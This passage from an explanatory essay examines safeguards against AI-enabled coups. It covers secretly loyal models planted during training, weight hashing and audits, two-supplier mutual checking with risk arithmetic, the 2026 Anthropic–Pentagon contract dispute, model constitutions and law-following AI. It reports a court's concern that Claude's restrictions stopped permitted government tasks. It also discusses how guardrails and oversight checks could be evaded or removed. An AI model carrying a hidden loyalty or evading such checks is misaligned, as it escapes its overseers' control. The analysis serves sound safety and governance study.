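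It also recommends taking a hash of each finished model. A hash is a short string computed from the model's weights, and in practice any change to the weights produces a different one. Davidson and Filan extended this idea in their interview. The lab would store a copy of the model somewhere safe for later testing, and the lab's chips would regularly check that the model they were running still had the same hash. These checks would expose later tampering but not a loyalty planted during training. Only an audit could catch that, and the detection experiments suggest that auditors need access to the training data or the model's internal workings.

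Any fine-tuning could also remove a model's guardrails, and researchers constantly fine-tune models for their experiments. Forethought has no solution yet and asks for more research.

Most of these technical measures do little against a president who wants robots that are openly loyal to him. If he can get a model's developers to write his authority into the model spec, he doesn't have to tamper with the model. The robots would then pass every test, because they would be behaving as intended.

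The third class of safeguards can restrain both kinds of leader, because it gives information and vetoes to people they don't control. Forethought wants labs to report what their internal models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. The reports would go to many of each lab's employees, as well as officials, independent experts and legislators from all major parties. AI systems would also alert outsiders if someone asked them for help with a coup. Contracts could give the lab and the government each a veto over dangerous projects. Forethought's example of a veto between countries is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb without each other's consent.

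### Two suppliers in one army

In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes an army that buys AI from two labs that trained their models separately, using OpenAI and Anthropic as his example. Each lab's models first audit the other's for secret loyalties. The army then installs both labs' systems in every robot, so that one controls the robot and the other can shut it down. If one lab's chief executive ordered his secretly loyal robots to surround the parliament, the other lab's system would shut them down.

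Assume, with invented figures, that each lab has a 10% chance of supplying systems with a secret loyalty that nobody finds. An army with one supplier runs a 10% risk. With two independent suppliers, the chance that both are compromised is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

The danger of a coup may be lower still, since the two loyalties might be to different people, who would have to work together. But the labs may not be independent. A foreign intelligence service could have agents in both, or both could buy training data from the same contractor. If p is the chance that one lab is compromised, and c is the chance that whatever compromised it also compromised the other, then:

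P(both compromised) = c × p + (1 − c) × p²

With p at 10% and c at 30%, the result is 3.7%. If c is 100%, the result rises to 10%, so the second supplier adds no protection.

The power to shut robots down is also dangerous. If each of two independent suppliers has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 19%, almost double the risk with one supplier. A disloyal system that can only switch robots off could immobilise most of an army while a few human soldiers occupied the capital. Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement, but whoever holds that switch would need checks too.

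Buying robots from two manufacturers isn't enough if both use the same lab's AI to design them, so Forethought also wants several labs involved in the design. Having two labs' systems check each other fails if one lab is so far ahead that the other can't understand its models. It also fails if a president persuades both labs to make their systems obey him, because neither system would then stop the other from helping him.

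A single centralised project would leave no second supplier, so the project's own AI would have to do the auditing, and that AI might have the same loyalty the audit was meant to detect. The army and the rest of the government would depend on one source, so a single loyalty or security flaw could be present in every system they used.

Forethought mentions that centralisation could reduce other dangers through less racing between labs, more money for safety and better protection against theft. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed central project could even make a coup less likely than it is now, because so little currently constrains the labs or the executive. He expects several regulated projects to be safer still.

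If a government centralises AI development anyway, Forethought recommends that it partner with private companies rather than nationalise the work, and that it let several organisations sell access to the project's models. Legislators, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and no single official would have too much power to make decisions alone.

### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

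80,000 Hours points out in its profile that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of them, but gives several reasons why safeguards would still help.

Some safeguards can't be changed without another party's consent. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and a leader who ends a reporting requirement takes information away from people who may be powerful enough to object. Removing a safeguard also creates problems for the leader and attracts attention. A chief executive who abolishes code review has to give his staff a reason, which is harder if the reviews don't waste their time. Safeguards that are cheap and waste little time should therefore last longer.

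Safeguards could also deter would-be usurpers if many of them are opportunists, as Forethought suspects. Someone who must first dismantle several safeguards has to decide to seize power before he has the means. Forethought thinks this might prevent most attempts, even if every safeguard could be overcome with enough effort. The size of the effect depends on how much of the risk comes from opportunists, which nobody knows.

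The argument from opportunism is more convincing for lab leaders than for heads of state. Without safeguards, a lab leader could come to control an automated research workforce without planning a coup. Lack of opportunity would no longer stop a president who is already removing checks on his power. Safeguards are most useful against him as a warning. If he has to repeal a law that stops robots from obeying one person, his opponents learn what he wants before he has the robots.

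### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A 2026 case tested contract terms as a safeguard. It concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, two uses of AI that could let a government do without reluctant soldiers and officials, though nobody in the case accused anyone of planning a coup.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the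 department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

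In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority's worry about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted. The majority held that weighing such risks is up to the president and the secretary. There is a democratic case for that view, since voters elect the president but not lab leaders.

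Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

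Forethought was right that a government can't change a supplier's terms alone. The Pentagon never got Anthropic to drop its two prohibitions, and its attempt was public and reached two courts. But the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of military work by OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. As of 11 September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal therefore disrupted the Pentagon's work for about seven months. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which other suppliers will remember if they consider refusing a demand.

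The case also exposes a conflict between two of Forethought's recommendations. Mutual checking works better with more suppliers, but more suppliers make a contract term easier to avoid. Suppose that each lab has a 70% chance of keeping a prohibition under pressure, and that each decides independently. A government with one possible supplier then faces a 70% chance of refusal. With four, the chance that all of them refuse is:

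0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, or 24%

A law that applied the same prohibition to every supplier would avoid this problem. It would also answer the majority's objection, because elected legislators would set the limit, though the executive would still have to obey it.

### What the labs tell their models

A lab can also build limits into the model itself. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 includes a rule against helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately. The rule resembles Forethought's recommendations and may have been influenced by them, since Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, who both helped write the constitution, had commented on drafts of the Forethought report.

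Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some models it builds for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A government planning to automate its army would probably want specialised models, and Vincent's report describes the Pentagon's early use of frontier models tuned for the military. An ordinary version of Claude should refuse to help a general with a coup, but the public constitution doesn't guarantee that every specialised model would.

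Anthropic's constitution also doesn't legally bind the company's leaders. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, the Integrity Institute, a group concerned with online platforms, calls it an alignment tool and not a source of legal liability. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and that Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this.

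Making Claude's constitution harder to amend would protect it from a future chief executive, but would also preserve its mistakes. Mowshowitz writes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is obviously too early for this, since the document is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. For now, the best protection may be to publish every amendment, so that employees and customers notice if the passage on concentrating power disappears.

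OpenAI is more wary of letting a model judge which requests are good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey on that basis would make OpenAI a judge of morality for everyone. The company's Model Spec (2025) instead sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions and some "red-line principles" based on human safety and human rights.

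One of those commitments restrains OpenAI's own leaders. The company promises never to use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective. That would rule out an instruction to promote the chief executive's political views, but not a loyalty trained into the model.

Sam Altman's *Our principles* (2026) begins by contrasting possible futures according to who holds power, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI opposes concentrating power in a few firms. Such public statements could also embarrass a lab leader who later went against them, but they give nobody the authority to stop him.

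### AI that follows the letter of the law

Filan worried that AI that always obeyed the law could make countries too stable. The United States exists because part of Britain broke away illegally, and he thought it was probably good that parts of states can sometimes do that, especially in authoritarian countries. Davidson had assumed that a sensible version of today's law would leave enough room for change, but he conceded that in practice it might not.

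Davidson gave the example of California declaring independence illegally but with wide support in the rest of the country. Today the outcome would depend on what many people, including soldiers, decided to do. With an automated army, training would already have determined how it responded, even if nobody had considered the question at the time. Davidson thought no default would be neutral, because even an army that did nothing would affect who won.

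A similar problem arises in dictatorships, where the ruler writes the law. In December 1989, Romanian soldiers disobeyed their president and stopped using force against protesters. Robots trained to follow Romanian law might have kept firing. In a democracy, a president who captures the legislature and the courts can change the law one step at a time, and AI that follows the current law will accept each step. AI that followed an older version of the law would block legitimate reforms too.

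Forethought considers three ways an AI could handle cases where a rule is unclear, and finds a danger in each. The AI could follow what the people who wrote the rule intended, but this would give them power that nobody else could see in the text. It could defer to a committee or a court, which could then stage a coup by issuing absurd rulings that AI would obey but human soldiers would not. Or it could interpret the text itself, but it might then be misled by a loophole.

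Davidson suggested having AI predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Filan thought good faith was hard to define, but Davidson replied that AI can work with vague standards, as people do. Forethought's firmest advice is to put enormous effort into testing models on strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them. Testing would expose some bad answers, but someone would still have to decide what a good answer is in a case such as a Californian secession.

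### Laws and commitments by December 2026

Most of the new American rules restrain the labs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A fine of that size would do little to deter someone who expected to take over the country, so the law would help against a coup mainly through the information developers have to provide.

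Whistleblower protection could do more, at least until AI replaces the employees who might report a plot. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026), but the audits don't begin until 2028. If labs can automate their research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a secret loyalty could last a year and pass through several generations of AI models before the first required audit.

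Voluntary audits will probably come sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' December report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This carries out part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The auditors' ability to restrain a lab leader will depend partly on whether those standards give them enough access. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, and can withdraw from the agreement.

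Congress has three major AI proposals before it, and none has become law. Transformer compared them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause others.

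These powers would make it harder for a lab leader to hide what his models can do. But the president can fire the Commerce secretary. A president who wanted labs to accept "any lawful use" could threaten to delay approval for those that refused. Evaluators inside the labs might also give his government early knowledge of capabilities that Congress and the courts knew nothing about. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so some authority would remain outside the president's control. Giving the evaluators' findings to legislators from both parties, as Forethought recommends for sensitive information, would limit his control further.

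### When a safeguard moves power

Hadshar told Qureshi in an interview that she worries some safeguards reduce the risk from one actor but increase the risk from another. Government oversight, for example, may make it harder for a lab to stage a coup but easier for officials to abuse their own position.

Audits can also remove a check on the government. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly builds in a way to deactivate its systems if the government tries to use them to seize power. A good audit would find this mechanism and lead to its removal. In the AXRP interview, Davidson was nervous about a related idea, that employees might secretly alter a model so that it won't help with coups. He thought this was too similar to planting a secret loyalty, and that all such tampering should be taboo. A company could get much of the same protection openly by publishing a rule that its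 models refuse to help with a coup and letting auditors confirm that the models follow it.

How safeguards change the ranking depends on which ones a country adopts first. Audits and licensing restrain lab leaders, and if a country adopts only these, the president gains power relative to the labs. Limits on who commands military AI and on its use against citizens would restrain the president, but American lawmakers have focused more on the labs.

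Qureshi asked whether people can prevent power from becoming concentrated or can only change who ends up with it. Hadshar didn't think prevention was hopeless. She said that many people still have a little power each, through their votes and their work, and that AI could help them coordinate much faster than before. But she pointed out that the same tools could also help coup plotters coordinate.
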